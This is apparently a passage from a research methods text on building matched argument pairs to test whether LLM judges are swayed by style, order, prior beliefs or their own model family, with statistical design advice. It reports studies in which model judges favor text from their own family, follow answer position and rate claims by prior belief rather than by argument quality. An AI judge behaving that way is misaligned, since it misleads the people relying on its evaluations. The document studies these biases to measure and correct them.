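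Matching the difficulty of real errors is harder. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 papers from AI conferences and tested systems that write peer reviews. Human raters checked a sample of 50 contradictions and found that 34% didn't fit coherently with the neighboring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. The best system caught more than 70% of the contradictions that concerned a paper's main claim. When it reviewed papers that had been withdrawn by their authors because of real errors, it raised a problem similar to the stated reason for withdrawal in only 26% of cases. The withdrawn papers came mostly from mathematics and physics, while the systems were designed for machine learning papers, so the difference in field may explain part of the gap.

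Planted errors can be hard to find. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test on 115 real papers, each with one planted error, in which the best system caught 27% of the errors.

### A benchmark with four kinds of planted error

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* is a detailed attempt to control difficulty. Li and colleagues took 2,092 questions from public collections on medicine, law, science, mathematics, logical fallacies and general knowledge. Each question came with a correct answer, which GPT-4o expanded to a few sentences when it was only a multiple-choice option. GPT-4o then wrote a second answer to each question with one of four types of error, 523 answers per type.

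| Planted error | What the edit does | Accuracy of the seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| Factual fabrication | Adds a plausible but unsupported claim | 67–97% |
| Logical reversal | Flips one relationship, such as cause and effect | 88–99% |
| Overclaim | Removes hedges and makes the claim absolute | 94–99% |
| Omission | Deletes an essential limiting condition | 86–95% |

Logical reversal comes closest to a validity edit. It includes confusing a necessary condition with a sufficient one, which is the mistake in the reversed bridge argument. But a reversed relationship is often also false, so a judge that knows the subject can reject the answer without following its reasoning. The judge is also instructed to choose the better answer overall, rather than to decide whether a conclusion follows.

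#### Screening for subtlety

A separate GPT-4o call scored each flawed answer's subtlety from 1 to 5, where 5 meant only an expert would notice the error. GPT-4o rewrote any answer that scored below 4, up to three times, but 431 answers still scored below 4. One researcher confirmed by hand that these contained the intended errors, and leaving them out changed no judge's score on any measure by more than 2.4 points.

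The subtlety scores were only weakly related to actual difficulty. Their correlation with the judges' accuracy was −0.115, where −1 would mean that subtler errors were always harder to catch and 0 would mean no relationship.

Screening for subtlety can also favor failed edits, because an answer with no error looks like one whose error is well hidden. The paper describes a manual review of the 431 low-scoring answers but not of the 1,661 that passed, where failed edits are more likely. The judges' high accuracy suggests that failed edits were rare, but the same screening could do more damage in a harder set.

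#### The ceiling and the harder subsets

The seven judges, released in 2024 and 2025, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two Claude 4.5 models, two Gemini 2.5 models, and Llama 3.3 70B. Most scored above 90% on most measures, which makes it hard to see differences between judges or effects of style. Li and colleagues therefore made two harder subsets.

The first subset contains the 245 items on which at least one of the seven judges made a mistake. This selection is circular, because one judge's careless mistake is enough to make an item count as hard. Only 16 of the 245 items involve reversed logic, so the subset also provides little evidence about validity.

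For the second subset, Gemini 2.5 Pro added a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the flawed one. It succeeded for 139 of about 288 items. Accuracy ranged from 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 51% for GPT-4o mini, so there was no longer a ceiling effect. However, the two answers differ in several respects, and a judge has to weigh the minor flaw against the planted error. A judge that picks the "wrong" answer may have missed the planted error or given it less weight. This subset also has no polished or padded versions, so it can't show whether style has more influence when errors are harder to find.

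Li and colleagues emphasize that the two judges that scored highest on omissions in this subset, Llama 3.3 70B (57%) and GPT-4o mini (52%), were among the worst overall. With only 30 omission items, neither score is clearly better than guessing. The stronger judges scored 33–38%, so they tended to prefer the answer with the missing condition, possibly because Gemini had added true statements to it.

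#### Right in both versions

Every item in the main set has a plain, a polished and a padded version. Polishing makes the tone more formal and authoritative and keeps the length within 20% of the original. Padding roughly doubles the length of the flawed answer only. A judge counts as robust only if it is correct both before and after the edit.

| Judge | Same verdict, plain and polished | Correct in both | Correct in both, plain and padded |
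|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.5% | 90.3% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.6% | 82.8% | 51.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.1% | 93.7% | 92.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.3% | 93.0% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.4% | 93.2% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.1% | 95.0% | 64.0% |

The difference between the first two columns is the share of items the judge got wrong both times. For GPT-4o mini this is 7.8% of items, which would have counted as robust under a simple consistency score.

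The rule is sensible for choosing a judge, but it doesn't isolate the effect of style. Suppose one judge is right about 60% of the plain pairs and gives the same verdicts after polishing. Another is right about 90% of the plain pairs, but polishing causes it to get a third of those wrong. Each judge is right about both versions 60% of the time, although style has no effect on the first and a large effect on the second. Reporting accuracy on the plain pairs alongside the stricter score would show the difference.

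The padding and polishing tests aren't comparable, although padding seems to matter far more. Padding changes only the flawed answer, which gives that answer an advantage with any judge that favors long answers. According to the paper, polishing rewrites both answers, so a general preference for formal prose would cancel out. Measuring that preference would require crossed pairs like those in RM-Bench.

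#### A second writing model

To see how far the results depended on GPT-4o's errors, Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers for 200 of the items. The questions, correct answers, instructions and subtlety screening stayed the same.

| Planted error | Fall in accuracy across judges (points) | Correlation between the judges' two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Factual fabrication | 22–40 | 1.00 |
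| Logical reversal | 3–24 | 0.91 |
| Overclaim | 5–26 | 0.84 |
| Omission | 5–16 | 0.25 |

Every judge did worse on every type of error, although the average subtlety score was almost the same (3.88, compared with 3.82 for the full original set). Claude may have disguised its errors better, or more of its edits may have failed to create an error at all. The subtlety score can't show which explanation is right, but people could find out by checking the 200 answers.

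The rankings mostly held, except for omissions, where the judges' scores were too close together to rank reliably. A benchmark like this can therefore help someone choose between judges. It can't say what share of logical errors a judge will catch in practice, since that share changed by up to 24 points when a different model wrote the errors. (Whether a model has an advantage in judging its own edits is a separate problem, which requires crossing writing models with judges.)

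### Starting from real texts

Another approach takes the content from real documents and varies only how models present it. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) used 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Models extracted each paper's methods, experiments and results, then used them to write new abstracts in the voices of 30 personas, ranging from a "Sleep-Deprived PhD Student" to well-known researchers such as Yann LeCun. Each new abstract had to stay within 15 words of the original's length.

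GPT-4o then compared abstracts of the same paper and said which made the stronger claims. The researchers converted these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each writer a strength π and assumes that A beats B with probability

π_A / (π_A + π_B)

A persona three times as strong as another should win 75% of their comparisons. To check GPT-4o's choices, 42 people with computer science degrees judged 69 of the pairs. The majority's choice matched GPT-4o's on 88.4% of those pairs.

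This agreement shows that GPT-4o can recognize bolder claims, but it doesn't show that the abstracts differ only in style, because the participants didn't check whether the content had stayed the same. The study defines a stronger style as one that generalizes a method's applicability and highlights its novelty and impact. These are changes in the claim under the stricter definition of a style rewrite. A judge that prefers the cautious abstract may be right that the results don't support the bold one.

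The study also reports that papers with bolder original abstracts had more citations, about 25 more per point on the scale, after controlling for review scores, field and year. Reviewers' ratings were unrelated to boldness. Since the researchers didn't change the abstracts that readers saw, the citation result isn't evidence that bold wording caused the additional citations. Papers with wide applications may have both bolder abstracts and more citations.

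For matched pairs, the scale is the most useful part because it includes the original abstracts that people wrote. The personas' win rates against the originals ranged from 14% to 94%, and about two thirds scored higher than the originals. Qiu and colleagues also found restrained styles harder to generate. An experimenter could use the same method to check whether an "ornate" version is more ornate than almost anything people write.

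#### Advocates of differing skill

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used a less controlled design to get closer to real disputes. They chose 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Four language models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty set-ups of model judges then read one argument per side, each by a different advocate, and decided the cases.

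The advocates appeared on either side at random, so a judge that ignored the quality of advocacy would let each win about half the time. The study measures persuadability as the distance from that half:

|wins of advocate 1 − wins of advocate 2| / (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the result is (75 − 25)/200 = 0.25. Every judge was persuadable to some degree. In each judge's most uneven pairing of advocates, the stronger one won between 63% and 91% of the time.

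The stronger advocate may have found better legal points or expressed similar points better. To separate these explanations, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If the weaker advocates had lacked good points, the summary should have narrowed the gap. The gap did narrow for 14 of the 20 judges, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In a more direct test, two of the models each argued against a copy of itself, and only one side had the summary. That side won more often in all eight comparisons, by margins from 51–49 to 68–32.

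Content therefore mattered, but Suttle and Lillis say they can't tell how much it mattered relative to form. A crossed design would help. A rewriting model could put the strong advocate's points in the weak advocate's style and vice versa, with the usual checks that no point was lost.

Human experts' judgments did little to show which arguments were better. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100. Both graduates, like the model judges, rated GPT-5.1 highest. The model judges also consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did. The model judges may have been responding to style, but this difference is weak evidence for that because the graduates disagreed so often.

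Low persuadability doesn't necessarily make a judge good, either. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was the least persuadable judge when it heard both sides, but it reversed its original decision 82% of the time after hearing only the opposing side. Its low persuadability probably came from being bad at telling the arguments apart rather than from resisting clever advocacy.

### The case for artificial pairs and the case against

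The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in 1983 that artificial experiments are often not meant to predict everyday behavior. They can test a theory's predictions about what happens in the laboratory, or show what can happen, even if it rarely does. If a judge accepts the invalid bridge argument only when the bridge is a "noble span", wording can change its verdict, whether or not the argument is typical.

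Failure on an artificial argument can be even more worrying than failure on a realistic one. The bridge argument is short and needs no outside knowledge, so if a judge loses track of the logic, the failure is hard to blame on length or missing knowledge. Passing the same test is much less reassuring, because a judge that can follow a three-sentence argument may still be unable to follow a three-page one.

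The main objection concerns the size of the effect. Suppose ornate wording lowers a judge's criterion by half a unit. In an easy set, where d' is 4 and the criterion starts at 0, the judge goes from accepting 2% of invalid arguments to accepting 7%. In a hard set, where d' is 1, the judge goes from 31% to 50%. In signal detection terms, style has the same effect in both sets, but it raises acceptance of invalid arguments much more in the hard set.

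Reporting d' and c only partly solves this problem. The shift in c depends on how ornate the rewrites are, and a judge may rely more on style when it can't follow the reasoning. We therefore can't use a result from easy, artificial pairs to calculate how many bad decisions style causes in a court or at a conference.

### Practical compromises

One compromise is to edit real arguments. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) changes the reasoning in real papers and compares damaging edits with edits that leave soundness intact. Annotators found that 90.2% of the damaging edits harmed soundness, 91.3% were plausible and 79.4% were minimal. About a fifth were therefore larger than necessary, so the realism comes with some loss of control.

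The flaw should also suit the text. *FLAWS* (2025) has a model list each paper's main claims and then write an error that undermines one of them, because an error from a fixed list may have nothing to do with the paper's argument. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) places fallacies, such as confusing necessary and sufficient conditions, in an advocate's reply to a judge's question, so the flawed step is part of an exchange, as it would be in court.

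Online debates are another source of material. *“Reasoning” with Rhetoric* (Verma, Jaidka and Churina, 2025) presents 38,000 counter-arguments that models produced by revising replies from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum in different styles. People preferred the stylized versions to the original outputs. Before using them as matched pairs, an experimenter would have to check that each revision kept the same evidence.

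Naturalness ratings are most useful if the raters don't know which passages were edited. The annotators of the edited papers saw the changes highlighted, so their ratings can't show whether an ordinary reader would notice anything odd. A better test is to mix edited and unedited passages and ask raters which ones were edited. The result is good if they suspect edited and unedited passages at similar rates, such as 30% and 28%, and poor if they suspect the edited ones much more often, such as 30% against 5%.

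Testing an edit at several strengths shows whether its effect depends on an extreme version. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) has a model alter one, two or three sentences of a text, for example by reversing cause and effect, and includes harmless paraphrases at three strengths as a control. An experiment on style could similarly use versions of an argument with one, two or four images. If only the version with four images sways the judge, and people rarely use more than one, the effect is real but probably unimportant in practice.

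Finally, the experiment can include a sample of arguments that no model wrote or revised. Abdulhai and colleagues found that essays written with heavy help from language models relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while essays people wrote on their own drew more on personal experience. A set in which a model wrote or revised everything may therefore contain few of the anecdotes found in real arguments. If judges rank similarly on the unedited sample and the artificial pairs, the pairs are a more credible way to choose between judges. However, the unedited arguments need reliable labels, and the law graduates' disagreements show that these are hard to get.

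Experimenters can also look for existing pairs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) avoids artificial edits by finding items in real data sets that differ in only a few recorded features. This works well for tables, where every feature has its own column. To use the method on arguments, experimenters would first have to code each argument's premises, conclusion and style, and two arguments with the same codes could still differ in other ways.

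Whatever the source, someone should read a sample of the finished pairs in full. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a collection in which a length limit had cut off one model's texts without warning, which created a false effect. Larger samples, a replication, a controlled manipulation and an analysis of the mechanism all made the effect more convincing. The researchers found the fault only by inspecting the texts by hand.

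## Counterbalancing models, topics and order

Even a well-made pair can give misleading results if the judge always reads the ornate version first, comes from the same model family as the writer, or already agrees with the conclusion. Counterbalancing spreads these influences evenly over the versions so that they aren't mistaken for an effect of style or validity, though they still affect the judge.

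### Swapping positions

A judge picking the better of two versions may favor whichever comes first or second. The remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and average the results.

Suppose a judge's preference for ornate wording is 0.35 in z-scores and its preference for the first position is 1. It picks the ornate version with probability Φ(0.35 + 1) = 91% when that version comes first and Φ(0.35 − 1) = 26% when it comes second. An experimenter who always put the ornate version first would report 91%. The average over both orders is 58%, which is much closer to the 64% the judge would show if order didn't affect it. To recover the 64%, the experimenter must average the z-scores instead of the percentages, or include order as a term in the regression.

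Current judges still need to see each pair in both orders. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, showed five models 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. Claude Opus 5.5, the most consistent judge, changed its verdict with the order in 11% of pairs, and GPT-6 Luna did so in about 22%. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers answers containing advertising, reports rates of roughly 21% to 32% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

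No standard correction for text order would work, because judges differ in which position they favour and how strongly. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order determined Claude Haiku 4.5's choice in 908 pairs. The model picked whichever text came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 142 such pairs and mildly favoured the second text.

Style pairs are especially vulnerable to order effects because their two versions are meant to be equally good. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a 31-billion-parameter judge reversed its choice in 16.6% of argument pairs that people found nearly equal, but in 2.6% of pairs where people strongly preferred one argument. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that when a judge's choice depended on the order, its original verdict matched the reference answer 47–51% of the time, compared with 60–69% for stable verdicts.

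The reversal rate can also show whether a judge is unsure or is following position. If a judge picks its preferred text with probability p in either order, it names different winners in the two orders with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50%. If it ignores the texts and picks the first position with probability q, the reversal rate is q² + (1 − q)², which can't fall below 50%. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) use this to interpret a reversal rate of 78.8% for a judge from the Gemma 2 family. Uncertainty alone can't produce that rate, but a judge that picks the first answer about 88% of the time would.

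Many researchers count a pair as a tie if the judge's verdict reverses when the order is swapped. This removes the order preference, but it also discards any real preference the judge had on that pair. A regression on the individual verdicts keeps more information.

Order seems to affect human judges too, although the evidence is confounded. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. People chose the real culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. But there were only four stories, and each always had the same speaking order. The culprit's accuser went first in two of them, and those two may have been easier to solve. Swapping the speakers within each story would have separated the effect of order from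 the difficulty of the story.

### Crossing rewriting models with judges

A judge may favor prose from its own model family. This distorts the comparison within a matched pair if one version sounds more like that family, as when a person wrote the plain version and a model wrote the ornate one. Having the same model write both versions helps but may not be enough, because ornate writing leaves more room for the model's stylistic habits.

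Crossing means that every judge evaluates the work of every rewriting model. The table gives invented style effects in percentage points.

| | Judge from family A | Judge from family B |
|---|---|---|
| **Rewrites by family A** | 16 | 12 |
| **Rewrites by family B** | 10 | 18 |

The style effect averages 17 points when judge and writer share a family and 11 when they don't, so the own-family bonus is 6 points. Averaging all four cells gives 14, which includes half of the bonus. The experimenter therefore has to estimate the bonus and subtract half of it from the average, or use only the cells where the families differ. Keeping writer, screener and judge in separate families avoids the bonus, but then the experimenter can't measure it.

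Awuni and colleagues used a crossed design to measure the bonus. Judges from four open-weight model families compared answers that all four families gave to 194 prompts. Each pair was judged in both orders, and no judge saw its own answers. The table shows how often each family's answers won, counting a pair as half a win if the verdict changed with the order.

| Family | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference (points) |
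|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

A judge's bias toward its own family should be measured by comparing it with other judges of the same answers, as the table does. The more obvious method, comparing how a judge rates its own family's answers and other families' answers, would mostly measure quality here, because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the set and Yi's the weakest. By that method, the Qwen judge has a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge has none.

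The preference seems to come partly from familiarity. Each word fragment in a same-family answer was, on average, about twice as probable to the judge as one in another family's answer. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated bonus by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't treat that as proof that familiarity causes the preference, since predictable text may also be better.

Other results are less uniform. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favored their own text, nine marked it down, and three did neither. Han and Kim compared judges with the people who had originally voted on the chatbot answers. Relative to those voters, Claude Opus 5.5 favored systems from its own company by 17 points more than it favored other companies' systems, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so by 19. Claude Haiku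 4.5 had a preference of 14 points in the opposite direction. Two judges from one company can therefore differ more than judges from rival companies, so the analysis should treat each judge separately. (The voters may also have been wrong about which answers were better.)

Some earlier reports probably exaggerated self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge may pick its own wrong answer because it can't solve the question, rather than because it wrote the answer.

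Hiding the writer's name is sensible but does little by itself to reduce judges' preference for their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, it removed only about 8% of that preference. Most of the preference probably comes from the wording. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference disappeared when judges blindly rated lists of story constraints, which have no prose style and were chosen from a shared pool. Labeling a list as the judge's own still raised its score, even when another model had chosen the constraints.

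#### A taste that all the models share

Crossing judge models with writer models can't remove a preference that every judge shares. Žatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by the same five models. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. Across products, research papers and films, the additional preference for a judge's own text was only 1.9 points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6).

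These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the lesson for matched pairs doesn't depend on the exact figures. Both versions should come from models, or both from people. If a person wrote all the plain versions and models wrote all the ornate ones, adding more model families would not help.

Žatuchin's data also include a case in which an order effect looked like a model's bias against its own text. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over the human ones 63% of the time, far less often than the other models chose those same descriptions. But order decided Llama's choice for 72% of the products, compared with 26% for the other models, and this pulled Llama's figure towards 50%. Where order made no difference, Llama chose its own text 83% of the time, about as often as the other models did.

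### Both sides of every topic

Agreement with a conclusion can affect a judge's rating more than anything in the argument. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*. They built ConvinceQA, a collection of 27,756 arguments on opposing sides of 1,263 claims. Of the claims, 473 are matters of opinion, 442 concern misinformation and 348 are harmful. Fifteen models rated the arguments' persuasiveness from 1 to 7 under four prompts, including one that told them to judge the rhetoric whether or not they agreed.

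Models gave scores of 6 or 7 to bare assertions that matched their training, and 1 or 2 to well-made arguments for the other side. In one example, "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" scored 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" scored 6. People gave both sentences a 1, since neither offers a reason. None of the four prompts solved the problem for the harmful claims or the misinformation.

The average differences are smaller than these examples suggest. Negations of bare harmful claims scored 0.8 to 2.6 points higher than the claims themselves, depending on the model. Many of the judges were small models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters.

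A true statement might be more persuasive than a false one, so a judge that scores it higher isn't obviously wrong. Zahraei and colleagues addressed this by inventing a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, about whom there are no facts. After they trained a model on 1,002 documents praising Anvik, its rating of "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6, and its rating of one strong argument against Anvik fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the reverse effect. The average shifts were smaller, about 1 to 1.7 points, but they show that a belief can change the ratings without being true. Relying on such a belief is harder to justify when a judge decides whether a conclusion follows than when it rates persuasiveness.

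The same bias appeared when models judged debates whose two speeches had the same structure. The side with the true claim scored higher, and swapping the speakers' positions did not remove the advantage. Asking for explicit reasoning made the bias worse in 40% of conditions across the tasks. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' experiment with syllogisms, by contrast, step-by-step reasoning removed most of the content effect. This may be because a syllogism has a definite answer that the judge can work out, while a rating of persuasiveness leaves room to justify a first impression.

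People have the same difficulty. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, found that readers' political and religious ideology affected persuasion more than the debaters' language did.

The remedy is to argue for both conclusions on every topic in every condition. For example, a set with the argument that a bridge is safe because it passed its load test would also include "If a bridge fails the load test, it is unsafe. This bridge failed. So it is unsafe." Each topic then has eight texts, four for each conclusion. The conclusion a judge prefers therefore appears equally often in ornate and plain wording, and with valid and invalid logic.

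A judge's agreement with a conclusion can shrink the measured style effect by pushing acceptance towards the 100% ceiling, even when the original and its style rewrite share that conclusion. The problem is worse if different arguments appear in different conditions, because agreement no longer cancels out within each pair. Suppose agreement raises acceptance by 20 points, and a judge agrees with 70% of the ornate arguments but only 50% of the plain ones. The experiment will show a style effect of 4 points even if style has no influence.

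### One version per reader, or all four

Human readers should see only one version of each argument, since they may notice what changed in a second version or repeat their earlier verdict. A Latin square, a grid in which every item occurs once in each row and column, divides the versions evenly among readers.

| Topic | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Plain valid | Plain invalid | Ornate valid | Ornate invalid |
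| School | Plain invalid | Ornate valid | Ornate invalid | Plain valid |
| Diet | Ornate valid | Ornate invalid | Plain valid | Plain invalid |
| Tax | Ornate invalid | Plain valid | Plain invalid | Ornate valid |

Every group sees all four versions, each on a different topic, and every topic appears in all four versions. A lenient group or an unusually convincing topic therefore raises acceptance of all the versions equally. With 40 topics, the experimenter repeats the pattern ten times, so each reader judges ten arguments in each version. Including both conclusions doubles the number of versions and requires eight groups. The experimenter should also assign readers to groups at random and shuffle the order of topics for each reader, since people may become stricter or more tired as they go.

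A language model retains nothing from earlier sessions unless a memory feature is switched on, so it can judge all four versions of an argument in separate sessions. Each comparison then involves the same judge and the same argument, which makes it more precise than a comparison between different groups of people.

Separate sessions prevent a judge from comparing versions, but the order of the answer options can still affect the judge's answers. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), the order of the options in yes/no questions shifted gpt-5-mini's answers by up to 23.3 points towards the option listed last, although most other models were much steadier. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that ratings of single texts are also biased by the order of the possible scores and of the criteria in a scoring guide. Half of the sessions for each version should therefore list "follows"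 first, and the other half should list "does not follow" first.

The sessions must also be free of earlier verdicts. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic et al., 2026) reports, from 192,000 evaluations, that an earlier score in the prompt pulled the new rating towards it. Mixing the four versions throughout the experiment is also safer than running all the plain ones first, because a company may update its model halfway through.

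### Why arguments count as a sample

A researcher who tests ornate wording on 40 arguments usually wants to draw conclusions about arguments in general. The 40 arguments are a sample, just as the readers are, and another 40 would give a somewhat different style effect. Matched pairs control for how convincing each argument is to begin with, but ornate wording may still help some arguments more than others.

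In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized language researchers for ignoring this kind of variation, a mistake he called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no real effect. They found that, in extreme cases, tests that consider only the variation between people, or only that between items, give false positives at least ten times as often as intended, which is at least half the time for a test with an intended rate of 5%.

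In 1983, Sally Jackson and Scott Jacobs made a similar case for research on persuasive messages. They wanted experiments to include several messages per condition and to treat the differences between messages as random variation (Brashers and Jackson, 1999, *Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"*). Researchers elsewhere continued to treat stimuli as fixed effects. In 2012, Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny called this a "pervasive but largely ignored problem" in social psychology, according to *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Psychological Statistics).

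The statistical model should therefore let both the acceptance rate and the style effect vary. A logistic regression predicts the log of the odds that a judge accepts an argument:

log[p/(1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁V + b₂S + b₃VS + u + wS

Here p is the probability of acceptance. V and S are ½ or −½, as in the earlier probit regression, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ again represent validity, style and their interaction. The new terms, u and w, are each the sum of four random amounts, one for the argument, one for the topic, one for the rewriting model and one for the judge. The u term allows some arguments to be more acceptable than others and some judges to be more lenient. The w term allows ornate wording to help some arguments, or sway some judges, more than others. Leaving out w, a common mistake, makes the style effect look more certain than it is. The validity effect needs a similar term.

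Judges can vary widely. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark answers to difficult questions. The models averaged 96.5% accuracy, but the share of their errors that were wrong acceptances differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between models.

Three rewriting models are too few to estimate how much rewriting models in general differ, so it is better to give each one its own fixed term and report its results separately. A single replication with a second rewriting model can't provide that estimate either. The regression should also include a fixed term for the own-family bonus.

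### How many arguments, how many rewrites

The following example uses invented figures. Suppose the true style effect varies between arguments with a standard deviation of 0.20, or 20 percentage points. Suppose also that different plain and ornate rewrites of the same argument, together with random changes in the verdict, add variation with a standard deviation of 0.40. With N arguments and k pairs of rewrites for each, the standard error of the average style effect is

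√(0.04/N + 0.16/(Nk))

where 0.04 and 0.16 are the squares of the two standard deviations.

| Arguments (N) | Pairs of rewrites per argument (k) | Total pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 120 | 0.048 |
| 40 | 30 | 1,200 | 0.034 |
| 160 | 3 | 480 | 0.024 |

Quadrupling the number of arguments halves the standard error. Using ten times as many rewrites of the same 40 arguments reduces it by less than a third, and even unlimited rewrites couldn't bring it below 0.032, because the 40 arguments might be unusual.

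Treating the 1,200 pairs in the middle row as independent would give a standard error of only 0.013. A measured style effect of 3 points would then be 2.3 standard errors from zero and look statistically significant. With the correct standard error of 0.034, the same effect is less than one standard error from zero.

New arguments usually cost more than new rewrites, since someone has to write them and check their logic. If preparing an argument costs c times as much as preparing one pair of rewrites, the most precise design for a given budget has k = √(4c) pairs per argument, where the 4 is the ratio of 0.16 to 0.04. For example, if c = 9, each argument should have six pairs of rewrites.

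The same reasoning applies to models. Žatuchin calculated the chance of detecting a 5-point own-model preference in a crossed design. With five models and 200 trials for each combination of writer and judge, the chance is 66%. Increasing the trials to 3,000 per combination raises it to 85%. Using eight models and keeping 200 trials per combination raises it to 86%, with about a sixth as many trials in total.

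Resampling by argument is a useful check on the regression because it makes fewer assumptions about how the effects vary. A program draws 40 arguments at random, with replacement, from a set of 40, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the rewrites and verdicts for each argument together, because drawing individual verdicts would repeat Clark's fallacy. It then recalculates the style effect and repeats the whole process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results give an approximate confidence interval. If several arguments share a topic, the program should draw whole topics instead.

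#### Deciding what would matter

These choices give a researcher many ways to analyze the same data, so it is best to preregister the analysis by publishing the plan before collecting verdicts. Han and Kim preregistered their comparison of judges, predicting a median correlation above 0.8 between the judges' rankings of nine chatbots and people's rankings. The result was 0.67, and they reported that the prediction had failed. They also disclosed that they had dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results.

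The plan should state the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest style effect that would matter in practice. Suppose a researcher sets it at 5 points. With 40 arguments and three pairs of rewrites each, the 95% interval in the invented example extends about 9.5 points on either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of zero would not rule out a 5-point effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points, the researcher would need a standard error of about 1.8 points, which would take roughly 290 arguments with three pairs each.
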